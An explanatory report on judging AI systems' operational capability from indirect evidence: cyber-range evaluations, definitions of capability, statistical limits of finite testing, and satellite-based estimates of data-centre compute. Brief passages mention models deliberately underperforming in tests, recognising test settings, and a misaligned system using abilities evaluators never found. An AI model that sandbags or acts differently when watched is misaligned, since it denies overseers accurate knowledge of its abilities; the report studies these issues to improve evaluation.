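# What observational evidence can and cannot reveal about the operational capability of AI systems

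## What it means for an AI system to be capable in operation

Governments, companies and researchers often have to judge what an artificial intelligence system can do when they cannot watch it do the task. They work from indirect evidence: the chips and contracts behind the system, its test scores, the work it has produced, and the traces its activity leaves in the world. They are trying to judge its operational capability, which is what it would achieve on a given kind of task with the tools, people, obstacles and budget of real use. A test measures something narrower, so even a perfect score may not show how well the system would do in real use.

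*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a December 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers had planted no route through the defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He said it also provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team,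 since no such team was defending the network. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test could either overstate or understate the threat to real organisations.

AISI had faced the same difficulty in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, The Last Ones. AISI's ranges then had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. By December it had added defensive tools but not active defenders, which answers part of the question it left open in April.

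Performance is what observers saw a system do on particular occasions, in this case a set of runs on one simulated network. Capability is what the system would do if given tasks of a certain kind and difficulty, whether or not anyone has seen it do them. Propensity is how likely the system is to attempt something, regardless of whether it would succeed. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. Capability and propensity both affect scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that predictions of performance improved when they included propensities as well as capabilities. It gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, and is therefore less likely to succeed at persuasion.

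A system is ready for a task if it could carry out the task now, together with the people and equipment around it. Philosophers similarly distinguish between having a general ability and being able to use it at this moment. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, uses the example of drawing a house. Someone without a pencil still has the general ability to draw one but is not ready to use it.

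### Capability as a disposition

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, the philosophical term for properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. Its main example is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks, because a hard enough blow would probably break it. Fragility comes in degrees, and glasses can be compared even if they have never been struck with the same force. It also has a causal basis, because the material of the glass and the force of the impact together produce the break. An engineer measures fragility by finding the force at which the glass breaks.

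For an AI system the corresponding measurement is a function:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer. π (pi) stands for the properties of the context that might influence the behaviour, and θ (theta) for the properties of the system itself, which the evaluator does not observe directly. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of the behaviour given this context and this system. An evaluator tests a single system, which fixes θ, then varies π and records how the probability changes. This requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings.

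Voudouris and colleagues sketch how an evaluator could measure capability in arithmetic. The evaluator first proposes features that make a problem hard, such as the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Anyone can count these features before a system attempts the problem, which avoids the circular reasoning of calling a problem hard only because systems failed it. The evaluator then varies the features and plots success against them. One fair summary of the resulting curve is the largest number of steps at which the system still succeeds with high probability. An average score on a fixed set of problems doesn't show this limit. The paper compares such a score to dipping eight makeshift indicators (a piece of chocolate, a hand, some marked tubes of liquid) into a cup of tea, finding that five of them reacted, and reporting a temperature of 62.5%.

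Some properties in π make a task harder or easier, and the paper calls these task demands. Others, called incentives, make the system more or less inclined to do the task, such as a justification from the user or a hint that someone is monitoring the conversation. A capability is a disposition whose probability varies with the demands, and a propensity is one whose probability varies with the incentives. For a cyberattack, the demands might include how many weaknesses an attacker has to chain together and how new they are, while the stated reason for the request is an incentive.

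Evaluators cannot yet supply everything the account requires. As the paper acknowledges, no mature theory identifies which features make a cyber task or a mathematical problem hard for a language model. For example, AISI's two ranges, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, differ both in the strength of their defences and in whether the designers planted a route, so success on both gives no basis for predicting performance on other ranges. The lack of a theory also weakens the paper's proposal for tasks too dangerous to test, which is to measure the system on harmless tasks with similar demands and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure. This extrapolation is reliable only to the extent that the harmless and dangerous tasks really do share their demands.

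### Capability as success when a model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin start from an older idea in philosophy, that a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. On their version, a model has a capability if there are background conditions, such as a way of prompting it or sampling its output, in which it would reliably succeed when it tried. Trying here means only that the best explanation of an output is that it is directed at the task, and does not imply will or effort.

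One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model's output is an attempt at the task. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. The answer should change if the user changes 23 to 24, and stay the same if the user only rewords the question. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right but still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its correct answer is a coincidence and not evidence that it can add. The evaluator discards outputs that were not attempts and judges reliability on the rest.

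This rule can lead to a different verdict from the dispositional one. Suppose a model refuses 90 requests out of 100 and succeeds at nine of the ten it attempts. An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin excludes the refusals and leans towards calling the model capable, but cautiously, because it made only ten attempts. An evaluator who follows Voudouris and colleagues records a 9% probability of success under that test's incentives, but has not measured capability until further tests vary the demands and the incentives separately.

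The gap widens when the model never attempts the task, and discarding the refusals then leaves no data. Harding and Sharadin admit that perfectly effective safety training would be a problem for their account. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training had removed the ability. They mention a repair that requires some action leading to success to be practically available to the model. On that version, a model that never attempts the task would presumably lack the capability. The dispositional account could still credit the model with the capability, based on its performance on harmless tasks with similar demands.

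The two accounts also treat memorised answers differently. For Harding and Sharadin, a model that repeats an answer from its training data has not tried to solve the problem, so the success is not counted. A dispositional evaluator will count it unless the properties in π include the problem's novelty. If they do, the probability of success should fall on unseen problems.

The most important disagreement for operational questions is about how favourable the conditions may be. A model meets Harding and Sharadin's general definition if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of background conditions, so a model that works only with one elaborate prompt counts as having the capability. A user who will never find that prompt needs a curve over many conditions, which would show the model failing in nearly all of them. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin use a narrower notion, deployment-specific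 ability, which the evaluator tests by holding fixed whatever the developer controls and varying only what a user could change.

The two accounts agree that a content filter that blocked every harmful output would leave the model's own ability in place, although the model and filter together would lack it. Voudouris and colleagues compare the filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. An evaluator therefore has to say whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its filter. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so its results apply to the models without those safeguards, while the public uses the models with them. The definition of capability given earlier is dispositional, but it is still worth adopting the conditional account's practice of counting refusals separately from failed attempts.

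### Developmental and operational tests

Military testers have long distinguished between a system that meets its specifications and one that works in the field. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies report, describes how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) tests for both. Developmental testing verifies that a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing measures whether it can accomplish a mission "when used by representative personnel in the environment planned" for it. An aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

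The Air Force declares two formal milestones after a system is fielded. It declares initial operating capability when an ordinary unit, rather than a test unit, can use the system effectively. It declares full operational capability when the system has proved able to perform all its intended missions in various environments and the unit can also maintain it. The two declarations may be several years apart. These milestones are close to readiness as defined above because they cover the crew and maintenance as well as the machine.

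By this standard, Zero Energy was closer to a developmental test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the simulation left out, including a security team to respond to alarms, cloud services, real users and the old equipment that most organisations have. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Several of these differences from a real network made the attack easier, though real users and old equipment might well have helped an attacker. Both sides lacked representative personnel, since the simulation had no security team and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

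The National Academies committee found that the two phases cannot be cleanly separated for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions that their training data did not represent, and their developers retrain them as conditions change, so testing has to continue during use. An operational test of an AI system therefore goes out of date in a way that a test of an airframe mostly does not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for language models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so even in a careful copy of the planned environment, a model may not behave as it would in the real one.

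### A complete capability claim

The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra can hack secure companies" is too vague for any test to settle. A complete version would specify the task family, success rate, conditions and resources.

The task family is the set of tasks that a capability claim covers. The claim needs to specify it because a system that does well on one kind of task may do poorly on another. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image.

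The success rate needs careful interpretation because two models with different faults can have the same average. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and the other four never, which makes 24 successes in 40 attempts. A less reliable model could also reach 24 by solving six tasks three times each and three tasks twice each. With retries and some way of recognising a correct result, the less reliable model will eventually complete nine of the ten tasks, while the reliable one will still complete only six.

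Conditions include the obstacles, tools and human help discussed above. Resources are time, computing and money. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, perhaps the time of its fastest run. The success rate depends on the budget. Every completed run succeeded, but half took longer than the median, so a limit of 15.4 hours would have cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate to about one half.

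With all four parts in place, the vague claim becomes something like this:

GPT-6.2 Astra would gain administrative control of the research systems in about half of its attempts on small Windows networks with no cloud services and with defences like Zero Energy's. This assumes it has network access from the start and 15.4 hours for each attempt, at a typical cost of around $170. It also assumes that its safeguards are off, no human helps it and nobody responds to alarms.

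The longer sentence is easier to check and to doubt. It covers a class of networks, but the evidence comes from only one of them. The rate is also based only on completed runs, so it excludes any that stopped early.

### Sources of evidence and the bounds they set

Evidence for such claims comes from three sources. Inventory evidence is what an observer can count, such as chips, power, data centres, contracts and equipment, and it bears mainly on resources. Output evidence is what a system produces, in tests or as finished work, and it bears most directly on the success rate. External traces are signs of a system's activity that someone outside its developer can observe, such as an incident, a public transcript or network traffic. They come from real conditions, but an observer who learns of a successful attack can seldom tell how many attempts failed before it.

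These kinds of evidence usually set bounds on a capability and seldom give its exact value. A lower bound is the least that a system has been shown able to do, and an upper bound is the most that it could do. AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post, and expected that better software around the models, larger budgets or human steering could improve the results. Success raises the lower bound directly, though it takes statistics to judge how firm a bound a given number of successes provides. Failure doesn't lower the upper bound in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range with the tools and budget it had, but a more skilful effort to draw out its abilities might have done better. A lower bound also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so the perfect record there doesn't establish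 a minimum for how the same models would perform against a network with an alert security team.

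## What a finite number of tests can prove

One success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, while a failure may reflect only a poor prompt, a missing tool or bad luck. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a system's capabilities. Their reason is that testers have no principled way of telling whether they have seen the system's best performance.

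One of their examples comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions. With it, the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% in several. The original failures were real, but 5% was not the model's ceiling, since its score with the new harness and several attempts was twenty times higher.

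Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse by people. The only abilities that matter in that case are those people can draw out of the model, so evaluators could in principle rule out a danger if they were better than any attacker at finding it. Working with a version that has had no safety training, for instance, might give them an advantage. They would lose it if someone leaked the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and they might never have it against a well-resourced state. The exception does not cover a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator had found.

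Barnett and Thiergart write that a success "conclusively establishes" that the capability is present. That is true if capability means being able to do the task at all, but an operational claim also needs a success rate. At 95% confidence, one success in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.09%, and even ten successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 74%. One success in 60 is alarming when an attacker needs to get in only once, but ten in ten isn't enough for a company that wants its accounts done correctly every month.

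Failures set an upper bound on the success rate of one system, in one configuration, on tasks like those in the test, but not on the system's capability in general.

### The bound from zero successes

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p each time it attempts a task, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. It fails each attempt with probability 1 − p, so the probability that it fails all n attempts is

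(1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely an unbroken run of failures becomes. At 95% confidence, the evaluator rejects every value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the one that makes the chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 failures in 60 attempts, 0.05^(1/60) is about 0.951, so p is about 0.049. The test therefore cannot rule out a success rate as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, which gives 5% here.

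The 95% describes the method, which produces a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of test series, whatever that rate is. It is not the probability that this system's rate is under 4.9%, which would also depend on what the evaluator had reason to believe before testing.

Published upper bounds can differ even when the records are identical. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, reports an upper bound of 6.0% for 0 successes in 60 attempts, because it uses a two-sided interval that reserves half of the 5% error allowance for errors in the other direction. Its example is a customer refund system that must let through no more than 10% of attempts to obtain a refund over the limit. Zero successes in 25 attempts gave an upper bound of 13.7%, which left unresolved the claim that the system met this requirement, but zero in 60 was enough to support it.

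Solving the same equation for n gives the number of straight failures needed to rule out a given rate:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| True success rate | Straight failures needed to rule it out | Chance of 0 successes in 60 attempts | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 4.6% | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 54.7% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 94.2% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 99.4% | 1 |

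Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 thus takes 2,995 failures in a row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, compares these requirements with eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that produced harmful output at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 12% chance of producing none on a suite of that size, and a 59% chance on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. However, seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 by the 5% standard.

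### Small rates over many attempts

A success rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like inability in a test of ordinary size. Over ten thousand attempts, it yields about ten successes, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. That many attempts may be affordable. They would cost roughly $1.7 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

The probability of at least one success in N attempts is

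1 − (1 − p)^N

If the success rate per attempt, p, equals the upper bound from n failed tests, a user who also makes n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Sixty failed tests therefore cannot rule out a system that would very probably succeed for someone who made 60 attempts. Before relying on such a result, an evaluator needs some estimate of how many attempts real users will make.

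Tasks with several steps make this calculation harder. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a 2024 evaluation of two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. The evaluators divided a task into four milestones and started each model ten times from a prepared state at each milestone. Each model failed all forty of its attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues set out to find how many attempts a model could make in real use before the evaluators could no longer claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the whole task was at most 1%.

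The number of attempts for which the claim holds depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the claim holds for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps its progress, the claim holds for only 10. For a small success rate p at each milestone and a large number of attempts B, the chance of finishing is approximately Bp⁴ in the first case, because the model needs four successes in a row, and (Bp)⁴/24 in the second, because it can retry each milestone until it succeeds. An intruder who keeps a foothold in a network after a failed step is closer to the second case.

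### Concluding that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends the zero-success bound to a general test for absence. The evaluator chooses a threshold p₀, runs n trials, counts k successes, and checks whether k is too low to be plausible for a system whose true success rate is p₀ or more. If so, the evaluator may conclude that the capability is absent, in the sense that its success rate is below p₀. A regulator therefore has to decide how low to set p₀ before the test can begin.

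A rule that allows no successes needs the fewest trials, but it will often fail systems whose true success rate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and a system's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the system has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,995 trials, and the evaluator could then not conclude that its rate is below the threshold. Allowing one success reduces the chance of wrongly failing the system to about 8% but requires about 4,740 trials.

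Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, in which the evaluator reviews the evidence after each trial and stops once it is strong enough. They report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. No method with a 5% error rate can rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 before 2,995 straight failures, because a system with exactly that rate would produce a shorter run of failures more than 5% of the time. The 40% saving must therefore be relative to larger fixed tests, like the one that tolerates a success.

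Testing for many capabilities requires still more trials, since each capability tested is another chance to clear a system wrongly. A simple correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities, each test may err only 0.5% of the time, and ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes 5,296 straight failures for each capability.

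Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported negative findings from too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may still have lacked the capabilities in question, but the tests couldn't have settled whether they did at those thresholds.

### What the bounds assume

These figures all depend on the trials being independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by a design effect, 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. In Kaur's example, clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. With that correction,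 which Kaur treats as a rough approximation, 2,995 failures are equivalent to about 881 independent ones and rule out only success rates above roughly 1 in 290.

It isn't always clear what counts as a trial. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model described a test with 328 prompts and five sampled responses to each, for a total of 1,640 responses. Four of the prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that these figures support an estimate of the rate per prompt but not per response, although responses are what users receive. The same problem arises when an expert sends a model a hundred messages, basing each on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole exchange as one trial, because an independent repetition would have to start from the beginning.

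Results are more misleading when all the trials share a hidden cause. If a tool in the harness is broken, sixty failures amount to one failure observed sixty times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which some condition holds throughout a campaign with probability r, and every attempt succeeds when it does. An evaluator who treats two milestones as independent would estimate the chance of passing both as r², when it is r. If r is 10%, that estimate is 1%, a tenth of the true risk.

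The test tasks must also be a random sample of the tasks that the claim covers. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. Zero successes on one distribution of tasks place no limit on the success rate on another unless some further assumption links the two. For example, a system could succeed only on a type of task that is rare in the test but common in use.

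A bound also applies only to the model and harness tested. It lapses when the developer retrains the model or when someone writes a better harness, as Naptime showed, and it is even weaker evidence about the next model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nothing guarantees that milder "precursor" capabilities will appear first and leave time to prepare, as developers often hope. A dangerous capability could arrive together with its precursor, or before the next scheduled test.

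Finally, the system must try as hard in the test as it would in use. If a model deliberately underperforms in the test, the formula still gives a correct bound on its success rate when underperforming, but the relevant rate is its success rate in use.

### Capability across many environments

A claim about operational capability usually covers more than one distribution of tasks. For example, an attacker might face the networks of hospitals, banks and factories. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026, presented at ICML) studies how many tests such a claim requires.

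They begin with a task family, T. Each task t in the family has a distribution from which the evaluator draws particular items and a rule for scoring the output. Repeated runs of a model f on task t produce a distribution of scores, written P_t^f. A capability is then any function

C_T(f)

that depends only on these score distributions for the tasks in T. One such function lists the model's average error on every task, and another gives only the largest of those averages, the worst-case risk. If each pair of numbers to be added is a task, the worst-case risk is zero only when the model never adds any pair wrongly. The definition refers to the whole family, while the evaluator sees results on a finite number of items.

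Suppose the family contains m environments, such as types of network, and the evaluator wants the estimated error rate in each to be within ε (epsilon) of the true one. Wu and colleagues prove that when the environments have nothing in common, this takes on the order of

m/ε²

tests. The ε² is there because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving the margin takes four times as many. The m is there because a result on a bank's network carries no information about a hospital's. For 20 environments and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 8,000. The theorem only fixes how the number grows, so the actual requirement could be several times larger or smaller. It is no cheaper to look only for the worst environment, because the evaluator does not know in advance which one that is.

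Overlap between environments reduces the number. If the same items turn up in several environments, a single result can contribute to all of their estimates. The evaluator draws items z from one common distribution, q, and for environment i multiplies each result by p_i(z)/q(z), the ratio of how common the item is in that environment to how common it is in q. This works well unless some of the ratios are very large, in which case a few results dominate the estimate. A measure called the χ²-radius (chi-squared radius) captures the difficulty:

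χ²(p_i‖q) = the average, over items drawn from q, of (p_i(z)/q(z) − 1)²

V = the largest χ²(p_i‖q) among the environments, for the q that makes this largest value as small as possible

V is small when one set of test items can represent every environment reasonably well. The number of tests needed is then at most on the order of

(1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε²

where δ (delta) is the permitted chance that any of the estimates misses its margin.

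When the environments share no items, 1 + V equals m and the evaluator gains nothing. If 100 environments each draw with equal probability from half of a common pool of items, and q covers the pool evenly, then every ratio is either 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. Ignoring constants, this requires about one-fiftieth as many tests as testing each environment separately by the simplest method. Wu and colleagues also prove that methods whose ratios stay within certain limits cannot avoid this dependence on V.

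The theory assumes that the evaluator knows every environment and how often each item occurs in it. Nobody has this information for corporate networks, so AISI could not use the theory to work out how many cyber ranges to build. The theory does give a reason to build tests around weaknesses that recur in many kinds of network.

### Claims about every case

Some claims allow no exceptions, such as that a model never breaks a formal rule, or that no prompt will make it produce a working weapon design. Wu and colleagues prove that external testing alone cannot, in general, establish such claims.

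In their theorem the input is a string of b bits, so there are 2^b possible inputs, and the model is a logic circuit that fails on some of them. The evaluator may query any inputs, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and must estimate the total number of failures to within M. No evaluator can do this reliably for every circuit above a modest size with Q queries if

Q(2M + 1) ≤ 2^b/4

To prove it, they compare a perfect circuit with one that fails on a single block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random. Under the stated condition, the queries have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, all the errors are in untested inputs and both circuits give the same answers, so any estimate the evaluator gives is off by more than M for at least one of them.

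There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. The inequality implies that 270,000 queries cannot reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one with a million errors. If the evaluator chose those queries at random and found no failures, the zero-success formula would still show that fewer than about 1 in 90,000 inputs fail. The two results are consistent because a million errors among 1.1 trillion inputs is a rate below one in a million. Random testing can put an upper bound on how common failures are without assumptions about how the model works inside. Proving that there are none would require testing a large share of all inputs.

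For a dangerous capability, the exceptions are the rare inputs on which the model succeeds. Random sampling may be a poor measure of the threat, because an attacker searches for those inputs and can use the same one repeatedly.

A fair objection is that nobody trains a model to fail only on one hidden block of inputs. Real models learn general patterns from data, so their results on one task should carry some information about similar tasks. Wu and colleagues accept that such structure can make certification possible, and they give parity functions as an example. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd or even, and any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. An evaluator who knew that a model computed some parity function could therefore check whether it was the right one with a handful of random inputs, since a wrong one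 would pass five such tests with a probability of only 1 in 32.

The evaluator in that example knows the structure before testing begins. No comparable guarantee exists for a language model. The circuits in the impossibility proof are simple and need only check whether a number lies between two limits. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks but have not proved them. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that a particular model has a hidden block of exceptions, but it does mean that anyone who claims there are none must explain what, apart from the test results, rules them out.

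Knowledge of how a system works can sometimes show, without any tests, that it lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that GPT-2's design and training data are enough to show that it cannot process audio. Such arguments are most secure when the system is far from having the capability. *Safety Cases* (2024) also gives GPT-2 as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but warns that developers need a large margin of safety because later improvements to the software around a model are hard to rule out. AISI likewise considers capability tests a good basis for arguing that a weak system is not dangerous, but thinks that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger safeguards.

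## Counts of chips, power and data centres

Outsiders often cannot test a system because its developer has not released it or a foreign government controls it. They can still estimate how much computing power ("compute") the developer could use, since the largest data centres are hard to hide. To judge capability this way, they have to estimate how many chips a site holds and then what a developer could achieve with them. They can check the chip estimate and know roughly how large its errors are, but the inference from chips to capability is much weaker.

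### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* documentation, as of November 2026, explains the calculation.

Epoch's analysts learn of data centres from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, then look for them in satellite images. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Chinese substations are often indoors, so an analyst may see only the cables coming out.

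The cooling equipment matters most because it shows how much heat the site can remove, and therefore roughly how much electricity it can use. In images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, an analyst can count the fans on each unit. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model puts their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and a permit for the building lists a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

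The next quantity is IT power, the power available to the servers and network equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. A site's total power is higher still, since the cooling system itself uses electricity:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch assumes a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

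IT power then gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips, and the IT overhead accounts for equipment outside those servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch uses a combined factor of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia server's specifications. Analysts seldom know which chips a data centre contains, so they usually infer the type from the owner's recent purchases, allowing three months between sale and use. For instance, they assume that a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

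Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts the count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The denominator is an H100's peak rate for calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch believes most leading developers now use for training.

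Suppose an analyst estimates that a site has 100 MW of IT power and uses a non-Nvidia chip that draws 1 kilowatt:

100,000 kW / (1 kW × 1.74) ≈ 57,500 chips

If each chip is half as fast as an H100, the site has about 28,700 H100-equivalents. Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this site, that gives a range of 71 to 140 MW, or about 41,000 to 80,000 chips and 20,500 to 40,200 H100-equivalents. The range assumes that the analyst has identified the chip correctly. If the real chips performed twice as many operations per watt, the site would have twice the computing power but look the same from above.

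### Checks and errors

Product specifications suggest that the true capacity of a cooling unit could be up to twice or as little as half what Epoch's model predicts. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch found larger errors at first and then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of the model's accuracy at new sites than it would be if Epoch had fixed the model before making the comparison.

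Epoch used six sources to estimate the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Each type of source has its own weaknesses. An air-quality permit lists the backup generators a company plans to install, but plans change, and the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use at peak. A recent image shows what the company has installed, but estimates based on it have a wider margin of error.

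Epoch's worst published mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. It applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to a Microsoft building at the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, but the units were air-cooled condensers. The error was noticed because the resulting estimate, 1.5 gigawatts (GW), was unrealistic for a building of that size. An estimate only 50% too high might have gone unnoticed. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

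According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption were difficult to extract from satellite images. The Federation accepts that the images cannot show chips, but defends using satellites to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's method supports both positions, because it gets a usable power figure from the images but needs sales data to identify the chips.

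A rough power figure can be enough to test a company's claim, since a site cannot run more chips than it can cool. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter* counted 119 chillers at xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis in August 2025 and estimated about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* later cited images indicating 350 MW of cooling, compared with the gigawatt claimed for the site.

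Adding up known sites gives only a lower bound on the AI compute of a company, a country or the world. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute, up from the 10–20% that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated for an earlier dataset. The 90% confidence interval for Epoch's estimate was 30% to 78%, so the true total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database contains. Many of the sites missing from it are probably below 100 MW, but together they could matter.

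Analysts may also know a site's size without knowing who uses it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from larger companies, and the arrangement for a given site is often secret. A site's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that, as of November 2026, about a fifth of China's AI compute was in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third in April, before it changed its model, so the figure depends heavily on the modelling.

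These figures all measure capacity, much of which may sit idle. Epoch AI notes that data centres' average power draw is typically 60–80% of their maximum. The Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that average use of AI chips in China's computing centres was below 30%, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026).

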